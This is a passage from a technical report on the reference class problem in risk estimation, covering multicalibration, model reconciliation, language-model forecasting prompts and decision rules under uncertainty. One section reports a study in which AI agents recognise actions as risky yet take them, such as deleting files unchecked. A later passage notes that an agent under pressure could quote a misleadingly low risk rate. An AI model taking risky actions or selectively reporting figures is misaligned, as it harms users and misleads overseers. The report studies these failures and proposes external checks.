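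*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) uses simulated data to show why good overall accuracy is not enough. Random forests, which average many decision trees, often had lower overall error than linear models but larger bias within groups defined by sex and ethnicity. Searching for the remaining bias with a method that could only shift all predictions in a given range by a constant achieved little unless the researchers supplied the groups. Decision trees found much of that bias without them.

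Ye and Li also found that testing more groups and finer ranges of predictions improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall error, especially when it left few records in each group. The error can rise despite the proof that every correction reduces squared error, because the proof applies only to the data used to calculate the correction, and a correction calculated from too few cases fits their noise. Ye and Li recommend stopping early, and choosing when to stop by checking the error on held-out records worked well in their simulations.

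### Two models that disagree

Doctors can often choose among several validated models. Guidelines recommend aspirin for people at high risk of coronary heart disease but not for those at low risk. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a study that applied three established risk scores to a nationally representative population. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Chang and colleagues treat this as a form of the reference class problem, since each model in effect groups patients differently.

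*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, by Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein, gives a method for resolving such disagreements. The method takes the cases on which two models differ by more than ε and splits them by which model predicts more, so that the differences can't cancel out. The larger group is a reference class that nobody had to think of in advance. The models' average predictions for it differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average must be wrong by more than ε/2, whatever the true frequency is.

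Suppose one planner predicts 12 collisions per 1,000 trips on a set of 6,000 trips, or 72 in total, and another predicts 4 per 1,000, or 24 in total. If the log records 30 collisions, the frequency is 5 per 1,000, and the first planner's predictions for these trips should come down by 7 per 1,000. This is the same correction as before, so it reduces the first planner's squared error. The algorithm, called Reconcile, repeats the comparison until the share of cases where the two models differ by more than ε is below α.

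This is the basis for an argument that scale eases the reference class problem. When two models make very different predictions about many people, there is enough data to show that at least one model is wrong, provided that someone collects enough outcomes and runs the comparison. Both models can escape refutation only if they differ greatly about just a few cases. A system that makes a million predictions therefore doesn't face the problem a million times over.

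The data needed do not depend on how many features describe each case. Suppose both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and we want 95% confidence that they will end up within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases. The number of rounds scales as 0.1/0.05³ = 800. The number of samples scales as √0.1 × ln(20)/0.05^3.5, or about 34,000. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate the order of magnitude at best. With its constants, the original theorem limits the number of rounds to

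(B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²),

where B₁ and B₂ are the models' initial squared errors. In this example the limit is 25,600 rounds, 32 times the scaling figure.

Reconcile seems to need far fewer rounds on real models than the theorem allows. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models that predict outcomes such as reoffending, income and credit risk. The models in each pair had similar accuracy but differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. Every run ended within seven rounds, although the theorem's limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. After nearly all runs, the models no longer disagreed by that much on test data.

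Behzad and colleagues also used Reconcile to merge whole sets of models, one pair at a time. The merged model generally had a lower squared error than a majority vote or a model picked at random, and it stayed accurate when they replaced all but one of the models with random guessing. On the one dataset with a continuous outcome, however, averaging the predictions did better. The squared error also depended on the order of merging. On the income data, it was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. Two teams that start with the same models can therefore end up with different merged models, though they could then reconcile those too.

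Rare events need much tighter tolerances than these examples use. A tolerance of 0.05 allows a difference of 50 collisions per 1,000 trips, and every collision model in this example would meet it from the start. Suppose the operator wants two planners to agree within 1 per 1,000 on 95% of trips. At the overall collision rate, showing that a planner is wrong by 0.5 per 1,000 takes about 21,500 trips in the disputed class. If that class makes up 2.5% of all trips, the log needs about 860,000 trips.

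The method also requires both sides to accept the same data. This is a problem for the heart-disease scores, because researchers developed them on different datasets. Someone has to choose which patients to compare the scores on, and a score that performs worse on a national sample might still be the best one for a particular clinic.

### What agreement leaves open for one person

Two models can agree and both be wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* compares a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world, the true probability for each day is 0 or 1. Rainfall records would look the same in both, so a forecaster could not use them to distinguish the two worlds. Reconcile stops once the available models agree, when they may still be far from the truth. If neither planner uses rainfall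 as an input, both will treat wet and dry nights alike, and comparing them will not reveal any error this causes.

The paper also considers a man named Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. It does not determine Kasey's own probability, but because such cases are rare, an institution can send them to a panel of experts or give each person the more favourable prediction.

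Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises the more general objection that each person belongs to many groups. Hu is responding to the many writers on fairness who say that if a risk score is calibrated within racial groups, a given score "means the same thing" for people of every race. In one of Hu's examples, eight equally large groups of people receive a score of 8, which should correspond to an 80% chance of some outcome. The outcome's frequency is exactly 80% among Black people, among white people, among 20-year-olds and among 35-year-olds, but 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women.

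Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we define her reference class by race or by age, 67.5% if we define it by sex, and 70% if we use all three. We cannot tell from calibration by race and age which figure applies to her.

A multicalibration algorithm could test the combination of race, age and sex, and would then lower Emily's prediction to 70%. Hu replies that Emily has further attributes, and that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group of just the people whose outcomes it got wrong. Hu also argues that calibration is unnecessary if we know the right reference class for each person, since we could look up its frequency, and that if we don't know it, we can't say what a calibrated score means for that person.

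The group of people whose outcomes the model got wrong is not a fair test, because nobody can identify its members until the outcomes are known, as with Thorn's class of dachshunds that died young. But Hu's objection needs only the weaker claim that some relevant attribute may remain untested, which is nearly always true. The objection therefore defeats the claim that a multicalibrated score is a person's true risk. It matters less to an operator who wants accurate collision estimates over thousands of trips, and Hu accepts that multicalibration may make individual predictions more accurate.

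### Deep networks and prediction methods

Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, argues that deep neural networks can overcome some instances of the problem without anyone choosing classes. In traditional statistics, three aims conflict: a narrow class, a homogeneous class and reliable statistics.

In sentencing the drug smuggler Charles Shonubi, the court first used a class that was too narrow. It multiplied the 427.7 grams found on his last trip by eight, which made him the only member of the class. That estimate was later rejected for lack of "specific evidence".

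Buchholz thinks very large datasets can provide both narrow classes and reliability, because each record has thousands of features and there are many records. Traditional models with so many features would fit the noise in their data, but some deep networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Buchholz connects this to a form of homogeneity. The claim covers only prediction from data with very many features per case.

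Good predictions for new cases, however, show that a network is accurate on average for cases like those it learned from. Predictions for a small group can still be biased, as in Ye and Li's simulation with random forests. Höltgen also cites evidence that modern networks with very many parameters often need a separate correction to be calibrated even overall. And a network can't make up for missing outcomes. Even if the robots recorded millions of camera pixels on each trip, the operator would still have only forty rainy night trips without a collision.

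Höltgen treats every probability as the output of a prediction method and denies that there is a correct class or a true individual probability for a network to discover. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably classed her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the frequency for such women. Other doctors could use other categories. A neural network may use many more features, but someone still chose the inputs, the training data and the form of the model.

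On this view, the useful question is which sets of cases each prediction method is calibrated on, not which of Emily's three figures is her real probability. This avoids Hu's dilemma, but it means giving up the assurance about individuals that many people want from a risk score.

Höltgen also doubts that algorithms designed to guarantee calibration add much, and rightly points out that someone has to decide in advance which groups get their own prediction. Höltgen thinks adapting these algorithms to small groups of cases is not much better than predicting each group's average. That criticism applies to the robots' corrected model, which began with a single rate for every trip. It applies less to a model that already distinguishes between streets, because adding 3.6 per 1,000 to all its night predictions would keep the differences between streets.

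### Using the model on a new population

Höltgen proves that past calibration is evidence of future calibration when both sets of cases come from the same population. For example, if a model's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a population, at most about 0.4% of possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 0.05. The result does not cover cases from a different population.

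The promise that reconciled models will rarely disagree has the same limit. The planners that predict 8 and 19 collisions per 1,000 on rainy nights differ noticeably on only 0.04% of the trips in the first city's log. In the second city, 60% of trips are at night. If half of those were in rain, the planners would disagree on 30% of all trips and predict overall rates of 4.4 and 7.8 collisions per 1,000 for the city.

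Multicalibration can nevertheless carry over to a new population if only the mix of cases has changed. Let w(x) be the importance weight for cases with features x, meaning their share in the new population divided by their share in the old one. The model's average error in the new population is then

average over old cases of w(x) × (prediction − outcome).

This is like a test on a class, except that each case has a weight instead of being either in or out. If the program has already tested the model with these weights, or with classes that add up to them, the average prediction will be about right in the new population too.

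If the second city differs from the first only in its share of night trips, the weights depend only on whether a trip is by day or night, and the program tested both. The corrected model predicts 0.4 × 1.17 + 0.6 × 5.01, or about 3.5 collisions per 1,000, and the true rate is 3.4. The operator could have corrected the model before considering a second city.

Kim, Kern and colleagues named this property in *Universal adaptability* (2022). They proved that a model tested on a suitable family of weights estimates the average outcome in any new population almost as well as reweighting the old records for that population, as long as the relation between features and outcome stays the same. One multicalibrated model can therefore serve many populations without the new calculation that reweighting requires for each, although the proof requires only multiaccuracy.

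Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys whose participants differed in age and ethnicity. They used about 20,000 adults from one survey to estimate how many people in the other would die within 15 years. The table shows how far each estimate exceeded the true rate, in percentage points.

| Method | All adults (true rate 17.57%) | Aged 18 to 24 (true rate 2.23%) |
|---|---|---|
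| First survey's rate, unchanged | 10.10 | 1.57 |
| First survey's records, reweighted | 2.37 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 6.03 |
| Random forest after MCBoost | 0.52 | 1.76 |

The corrected model did well overall, but it still overestimated the death rate for the youngest adults by 79%. Reweighting estimated that rate almost exactly. Most of the model's errors for other groups were small relative to their death rates. A model with a low average error can therefore have a large relative error where the outcome is rare, as accidents are.

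In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voting rates and exaggerated the differences between an online sample and a reference sample. A model corrected with a form of linear regression stayed accurate when the weights followed a smooth formula. A model corrected with decision trees had considerable errors in that case but did well when a decision tree generated the weights. The tests must therefore suit the change in population, which the designer may not know in advance.

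Ye and Li make this condition more precise. Their limit on the error in a new population grows with the distance between the true weights and the nearest weights the program tested. The limit can exceed the original tolerance even when the program has tested exactly the right weights. If the new population contains only one class, the limit equals the original tolerance divided by that class's share of the old population. An average error of 0.01 per 1,000 over the whole log could therefore amount to 25 per 1,000 in a service that ran only on rainy nights.

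Ye and Li's theorem also covers the new population's own classes. For the model to stay accurate on, say, hilly routes in the second city, the program must have tested hilly routes together with the change in the mix of trips, not just each separately.

Other researchers have extended universal adaptability beyond averages. *HappyMap* (2023) covers individual predictions and ranges of uncertainty, and its guarantee also depends on having tested the right weights. *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies universal adaptability to estimates of how much a treatment helps different kinds of patients when nobody knows in advance how the patients will differ from those in the study.

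None of these guarantees covers a change in the risk itself. If cyclists on the pavements double the second city's night rate to 10 per 1,000, its overall rate will be 6.4, but the corrected model will still predict 3.5. The guarantees also don't cover fog, because the first city's log contains no foggy trips to test.

In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and Liu (2024) try to handle changes in the relation between features and outcome. They define the tested groups by features and outcomes together. They show that passing these tests is equivalent to invariance, an established goal in research on models that must keep working when that relation changes. Their correction algorithm outperformed other methods on real datasets with shifts. But a log from one city can't show which relations will hold in another, so the operator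 would still have to repeat the tests on trips from the second city, which could take years for the rarer classes.

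## How language models choose reference classes

A language model can name a reference class, which a model trained only on trip logs can't do. When asked about an election or a change to a database, it can propose a set of similar past cases, recall or look up how often the outcome occurred in them, and adjust that frequency for the current case. Researchers who build forecasting systems now instruct models to follow these steps in order, an approach they took from research on human judgement.

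### The outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the procedure in 1979. They thought that people making predictions rely too much on the details of a case and too little on the record of similar cases. Kahneman later called these approaches the inside view and the outside view. In the original procedure, a forecaster chooses a reference class, finds out how its outcomes vary, and makes an intuitive estimate for the new case. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates predict outcomes. The worse they predict, the further the forecaster moves the estimate towards the class average.

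Suppose similar software projects took 40 weeks on average, a team expects to need 20, and the correlation between such estimates and actual durations is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 40 + 0.3 × (20 − 40), or 34 weeks. This has the same form as the actuaries' credibility formula, with a weight of 0.3 on the team's estimate.

Kahneman often described a team he had joined to write a school textbook. Its members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague how long similar teams had taken. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The colleague had known this but still gave the same optimistic estimate as everyone else. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years.

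The best evidence about human forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament that US intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to a short training course that covered reference classes. The trained forecasters' errors were roughly a tenth smaller than the untrained forecasters'. The course also taught other skills, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using reference classes.

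In project planning, Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a method called reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that rail projects cost about 45% more than planned on average, and since 2004 the UK government has told transport planners to raise their estimates by amounts based on such records. Edinburgh's tram line was an early application of the method. Its promoters expected it to cost £320 million, while a forecast based on past rail projects estimated that a budget of £400 million had an 80% chance of being enough. The line eventually cost £776 million. One overrun doesn't refute an 80% forecast, but it shows that the outside view can improve an estimate and still leave it far too low.

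### An instruction in the prompt

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 1,568 past events from the prediction market Polymarket. A model forecasts each event at several dates before the outcome, and can search only news published by then. Its instructions include the step "Set the outside view first". The model has to find the base rate for "the relevant reference class", start from it, and adjust only as far as the evidence justifies. The researchers don't explain how to recognise the relevant class.

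Their prompt gives a formula for turning counts into a probability. If an event happened k times in n years and t years remain, the chance that it happens again in the remaining time is 1 − exp(−kt/n). For an event with three occurrences in ten years and six months remaining, this gives 14%. If all three occurred in the last two years, a forecaster who counted only those years would get 53%. The formula doesn't indicate which period to use. It also returns zero for anything that has never happened, which is the same mistake as treating forty uneventful trips as proof of safety. However, the prompt separately forbids a forecast of zero for anything possible.

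The researchers tested 12 models on 230 events from March to May 2026. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 to 2 here, and lower is better. Access to news and a calculator improved every model's score. The best result was 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market's prices and 0.771 for giving every outcome the same probability.

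These scores measure the final forecast. Ye and colleagues did not record which class each model chose, check its base rate against data, or remove the outside-view step to see what changed. The condition without tools, in which models had the same instruction but no access to news, comes closest to testing remembered base rates. In that condition, four of the 12 models did worse than they would have by giving every outcome equal probability. Wrong base rates could explain this, but so could overconfidence about the details.

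The researchers' selection of events also makes the set unsuitable for judging base rates. They dropped events whose actual outcome had an average market probability of about 95% or more. A question with a 97% favourite was therefore much more likely to stay in the set if the favourite lost. A model that forecast the correct frequency for all such questions would seem overconfident on the ones that remained.

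Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, used the same environment in *ALPHABET* to train the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air. They rewarded it for better Brier scores on 1,028 past events, each forecast at several dates. Its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on the 230 test events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on a second set of questions.

To find out where the improvement came from, the team saved the articles that the model had collected before and after training, then had several models forecast from each collection. Switching to the articles collected after training lowered the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. With no articles, the trained model still did better by 0.035. It may have learned better base rates for this kind of question,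 or just become less confident. The team can't tell which from this experiment, because they didn't examine the model's reference classes.

The *ALPHABET* prompt contains the same outside-view step, but none of the comparisons tests the prompt without it. BLF, a rival method in the study, makes the model start by writing down a base rate and then update it as evidence arrives. It improved the untrained model's score from 0.731 to 0.671. But BLF also averages four separate forecasts, which by itself tends to reduce squared error, so the score doesn't show whether starting from a base rate helped.

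### Prompts that mention base rates

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question with a plain control prompt and with 37 variants of it.

One prompt variant asked for "the historical frequency of similar events" and told the model to adjust from there. Another asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. The Brier score in this experiment runs from 0 to 1, and the models averaged about 0.22. The table shows the change in score for the most relevant prompts, with negative numbers meaning better forecasts.

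| Addition to the prompt | Simple comparison | Main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 100 similar cases? | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency | −0.016 | −0.011 |
| Rephrase the question first | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| Weigh several reference classes | −0.009 | −0.004 |
| Update a prior with Bayes' rule | +0.025 | +0.030 |

Both base-rate prompts helped significantly in the simple comparison, which treats the roughly 390 answers to each prompt as independent. But the four models answered the same 100 questions, so their errors are correlated. The main analysis accounts for this, and neither improvement is significant there after a correction for testing 37 prompts. The paper reports a corrected p-value of 0.77 for both, apparently because its table applies the correction twice. Applying it once gives about 0.13 and 0.25. The evidence is therefore less negative than the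 paper suggests and is compatible with a real improvement of about 5%.

A second round combined the two base-rate prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. The gain in the main analysis was only 0.004, which was again not significant. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may start from base rates without a reminder, in which case the prompt would help even less.

The prompt most relevant to this report asked models to list several reference classes, estimate the frequency in each, and average the results, weighting each class by how informative it was. This produced no clear gain. Schoenegger and colleagues again scored only the final probability, so we can't tell whether the models chose poor classes, misremembered the frequencies or weighted them badly. The harmful Bayesian prompt also began with a base rate, so starting with one was not enough when the model handled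 the later steps badly.

### Recall, neglect and rewording

A model can go wrong by recalling a wrong base rate, ignoring a correct one, or choosing an unsuitable class. Psychologists have mostly studied the second error, which they call base-rate neglect. In the earlier infection example, someone who ignores the 10% infection rate might put a feverish patient's chance of infection at 80% instead of 47%, because 80% of infected patients have a fever.

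*CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that both people and models do better when given counts instead of percentages. In the infection example, that would mean saying that out of 100 patients, 8 are infected and feverish and 9 are feverish for other reasons. It is then easy to see that 8 of the 17 feverish patients are infected. A planner's risk estimate could therefore depend on whether its records use counts or percentages, even when the facts are the same.

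Some tests of "base rate neglect" measure something else. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes an item with that label that is actually Kahneman and Tversky's question about Linda, a former student activist. It asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The question neither gives nor requires a base rate, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model could answer correctly, perhaps because it saw this famous puzzle in training, and still misuse accident statistics.

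More recent evidence suggests that models do use base rates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave two models a scenario about who is likely to be a doctor and who a nurse. Both adjusted their answers in the direction Bayes' rule requires, though not by exactly the right amount. They then judged a person who had reasoned the same way to be unfair, inaccurate and unintelligent. A model reviewing another's risk estimates might therefore reject a reference class that it would have used itself. Using a statistically useful class can also be unfair, but that objection should then apply to the reviewer's own use of the class too.

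None of these studies compares a model's remembered frequencies with real records or checks whether rewording a question changes the reference class the model chooses. The 2025 experiment measured the rephrasing prompt's effect on average accuracy, which could stay the same while individual forecasts moved in opposite directions. The change in Brier score varied considerably between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.127. But the prompt also asked for reasoning, so the new wording may not have caused the variation.

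An operator could test the effect of wording more directly by describing the same trip as "a delivery after dark in the rain", "a night run in bad weather" and "a routine evening drop-off", and requiring the model to state its reference class, the count and the source each time. If the robot, route and forecast are identical, any change of class comes from the wording. The operator could then check the stated counts against the log.

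### Agents that recognise a risk and take it anyway

A forecaster's work ends with a probability, but an agent also has to act. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested whether agents avoid actions that they can recognise as risky. They ran agents in a simulated environment with tools such as file systems and bank accounts, and collected 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky. Each case then became three tests:

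- The knowledge test described the situation in general terms, for example that an agent freed disk space by deleting files without checking whether they mattered. The model had to say whether this was risky.
- The identification test showed the model the full record of actions and asked the same question.
- The execution test put the model in the agent's position just before the risky step and let it continue.

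Nine models recognised the risk in more than 98% of the general descriptions and in 78% of the full records on average. They continued safely in only 13% of the execution tests. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was not clearly smaller for more capable models or for DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length.

The 13% is the rate of safe behavior in situations where a similar agent had already made a mistake, so it doesn't measure how often agents behave safely in general. In the original runs, before this selection, an automated evaluator found risky actions in 524 of 934, or 56%, and even those runs used scenarios designed to contain hazards. Every case in the knowledge test was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. Without harmless cases, the test can't distinguish knowledge of risk from a habit of calling things risky. The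 models also date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer agents may do better.

The study's remedy supports its diagnosis. Across eight models, safety instructions raised the average share of safe continuations from 14% to 45%. Adding a second copy of the model to check each proposed action raised it to 69%. The checker first received a general description of the situation, because the models had judged general descriptions more reliably than detailed records. A general description such as "deleting files without checking them" works like a broad reference class because it covers many past cases, while a list of file names covers only one. For most models, adding the checks reduced helpfulness little or not at all compared with the safety instructions alone.

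A better reference class prevents accidents only if the estimate affects what the agent does. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions. Estimates from a poor class flag 60 of them, and estimates from a better class flag 90. If a flag always stops the action, the better class reduces the number of dangerous actions from 40 to 10. If the agent heeds only one flag in ten, the number falls from 94 to 91. In that case, the operator would prevent far more dangerous actions by making the agent obey every flag than by improving the estimates. Kahneman's textbook team had the same problem, since they learned the base rate but continued with the project.

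### Three classes for a database change

Suppose an agent has to convert the order-number column in an online shop's live database to a larger number type, in a table with 400 million rows. Before acting, it writes down the event whose risk it is estimating: an outage of more than five minutes, or any loss of data, within 24 hours of the change. It then lists three candidate reference classes. All the figures are invented.

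| Candidate class | Changes | Incidents | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All structural changes in the past two years | 2,400 | 12 | 0.5% | Deployment log, matched to incident reports |
| Changes that rewrite a whole table | 150 | 6 | 4% | The same log, filtered by command |
| Rewrites of tables with over 100 million rows | 9 | 1 | 11% | The filtered log, matched to table sizes |

The rate for all structural changes is precise but mostly describes small jobs, such as adding an empty column. The rate for large tables is based on one incident and is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 48%. The agent therefore starts with the rate for the other table rewrites, which had 5 incidents in 141 jobs (3.5%), and gives some weight to the rate for the large ones. If the actuaries' constant k is 50, the nine large rewrites get a weight of 9/59, or 0.15, and the blended estimate is 4.7%.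 An agent under pressure to finish could have quoted 0.5% from the same log without saying anything false.

The agent also records what would make it change class:

- If a trial on a copy of the database shows that the software can make this change without rewriting the table, the agent moves to the 2,250 changes that involved no rewrite. Their rate is 6 in 2,250, or about 0.3%.
- If the database software has had a major upgrade since most of the rewrites, the agent sets the older ones aside. If only a few remain, it reports that it has no adequate class.
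- If the job will run at the busiest time of day and most of the recorded rewrites ran at night, the agent counts the daytime rewrites separately.

A program can check each of these conditions. A colleague's message calling the job "a quick tidy-up" is not on the list, so it shouldn't change the estimate. Learning that last night's backup failed shouldn't change it either, because the backup affects how much damage an incident would do, not how often rewrites cause incidents. The failed backup may still be a good reason to stop.

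The operator can make the action depend on the estimate by keeping permission to alter the database outside the agent's control. A separate program would rerun the agent's queries, compare the counts, and grant permission only if the estimate is below a limit that people have set. This would catch an invented count or a class that doesn't match the command, but it would miss the omission of a relevant feature that nobody thought to record. For example, engineers may have carried out all 150 rewrites themselves, watching the system and stopping when something looked wrong. If so, the record should state next to the 4.7% that none of the rewrites were done by an unsupervised agent.

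## Deciding how to act when no class fits

The delivery robot's operator now has several estimates of the collision risk on a rainy night and can't tell from the records which is right, but still has to decide whether to send the robot out. Suppose a completed trip is worth 10 and a collision costs 1,000. If the chance of a collision is p, the trip is worth 10 − 1,000p on average, so it breaks even at 10 collisions per 1,000 trips.

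### When the choice of class matters

A planner can list its estimates side by side, with the class or method behind each one and what it implies for the decision.

| Basis of the estimate | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Average value of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Rainy nights, blended with all nights | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Rainy nights, blended with another city's | 7.4 | 2.6 |
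| Rainy nights, blended with separate effects of rain and darkness | 13 | −3 |
| Pollock's formula | 14 | −4 |
| 95% upper bound from the forty rainy night trips | 72 | −62 |

The operator knows that night trips are more dangerous than day trips, so it has no good reason to use the overall rate. The bound of 72 is an upper limit on the danger that the record could have missed by chance, not an estimate. The remaining figures range from 4.6 to 14, and the break-even point lies within that range, so the choice of class changes the decision.

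The choice of reference class often doesn't change the decision. If a collision cost 100, the break-even risk would be 100 per 1,000, and every figure in the table would support going. At a cost of 10,000, the break-even risk would be 1 per 1,000, and every figure would support staying in. A planner can check this before anyone argues about classes or pays for more data.

The range from 4.6 to 14 reflects only the choice of class and method. Each figure also has its own chance error, which the planner should report separately.

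### Records with no events

After n independent trips without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision risk per trip is the value of p at which the chance of such a record, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. This bound equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 7.2% for forty trips. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small medical trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. Doctors often use the approximation 3/n, which gives 7.5% for forty trips. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

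The 95% level is a convention. The robot's bound would be 5.6% at the 90% level and 3.4% at the 75% level, both well above the break-even risk of 1%.

Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan trials. Up to 31% of patients who start on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients took an additional protective treatment and none lost hearing, researchers could conclude with 90% confidence that the rate was below 31%. Ruling out higher rates of a rare harm takes far more cases. The robot would need 299 trips without a collision to bring the 95% upper bound on its collision rate below 10 per 1,000. Even if rain were harmless and the true rate were 5 per 1,000, the robot would have only a 22% chance of achieving that record, so an operator who insisted on it would usually keep a worthwhile service shut.

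*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues against using such bounds in decisions. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gave false positives, and the records contained none. Her chance of having the disorder was less than 2% if the false-positive rate was set at the upper bound of 3 in 13,000, but 5.3% at the paper's best estimate of 1 in 14,000. Using a cautious figure for false positives made the more serious risk, that Casey had the disorder, look smaller.

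Using upper bounds also favours options whose dangers are well documented. If the alternative to the robot were a motorcycle courier with a known rate of 50 collisions per 1,000 trips, a planner that compared 50 with the robot's upper bound of 72 would choose the motorcycle.

Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from a prior distribution that uses everything known about the risk. Priors meant to express ignorance are unsuitable because they give different estimates when no events have occurred. For the robot's forty trips, a uniform prior gives an average risk of 24 per 1,000, another common choice gives 12, and a third gives zero. The first two estimates favor staying in, while the third favors going.

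In Winkler and colleagues' main example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for X-rays without a serious reaction, and the old agent caused 1.5 reactions per 1,000. The upper bound for the new agent is 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. Winkler and colleagues instead choose a prior that has the old rate as its average and gives a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. The estimate becomes 0.022%, a seventh of the old rate. This seems too low after only 167 patients. It is also unstable, since a reaction in the next patient would raise it to about 0.5%. The prior puts most of its weight very close to zero, so even a short record without reactions lowers the estimate sharply.

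Engineers who don't want to specify a whole prior can use conservative Bayesian inference, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes. That paper (2022) asks assessors only for statements they can support, such as being 80% confident that a failure rate is at most some value ε. It then finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with those statements. With confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and no failures in n independent trials, the confidence that the rate is at most b is

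θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose the robot's engineers are 80% confident that the rate on rainy nights is at most 5 per 1,000. After forty uneventful trips, they can be 83% confident that the rate is at most 10 per 1,000. Reaching 95% would take 310 uneventful trips in total, or 149 if they had been 90% confident at the start. After forty trips, nearly all their confidence still comes from their initial judgement.

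*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends the method to unclear records. If assessors know that two failures occurred but not which kind each was, they calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest.

### Conditions missing from the records

The forty trips took place in drizzle, so without further assumptions, the chance of a collision in storms or fog could be anything from 0 to 1. The operator can still calculate upper and lower limits on the risk of the service as a whole. In the second city, the reweighted rate for recorded kinds of trip was 3.4 per 1,000. If 2% of trips fall in unrecorded conditions, the overall rate is at least 0.98 × 3.4 = 3.3 per 1,000 and at most 0.98 × 3.4 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 23.3 per 1,000.

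The upper figure assumes a collision on every unrecorded trip, which is rarely plausible. A more useful calculation is how dangerous those trips would have to be to change the decision. The overall rate reaches 10 per 1,000 only if the unrecorded trips average 333 collisions per 1,000. Engineers who can't estimate the risk in fog may still be confident that it is below one in three. If unrecorded conditions made up less than 0.66% of trips, the service would break even even with a collision on every one of them.

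A profitable service can include trips that nobody should make. If foggy trips had 100 collisions per 1,000, each would lose 90 on average while the service as a whole made money. A robot that can detect fog should therefore decide separately whether to make foggy trips. The overall bound is more useful for conditions that the robot can't recognise.

A less extreme approach assumes a limit on how wrong the records could be. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) considers a choice between two treatments based on outdated records, when outcomes may have shifted by up to α. In the worst case, always choosing one treatment loses α, while choosing at random loses half as much. So a doctor should commit to the treatment with the better record only if its recorded advantage exceeds α. But α can't be estimated from the old records, so someone has to judge how much outcomes could have shifted.

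### Rules for a range of probabilities

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares decision rules using a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Four of the six bets on offer are enough to show the differences:

| Bet | Payment if heads | Payment if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 4 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed | 2.35 | 2.35 |

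One rule is to pick a best guess for the probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. That is the tails bet if the guess is below 40%, the mixed bet if it is between 40% and 67%, and the heads bet if it is higher. Troffaes objects that the guess determines the choice even though any guess within the range is arbitrary.

Another rule is to choose the bet whose lowest possible expected value is highest. That is the fixed payment of 2.35, because the mixed bet's expected value could be as low as 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 2 = 2.28, and the heads and tails bets could do worse. But the fixed payment can't be the best bet, because at every probability of heads, at least one other bet has an expected value of 2.4 or more.

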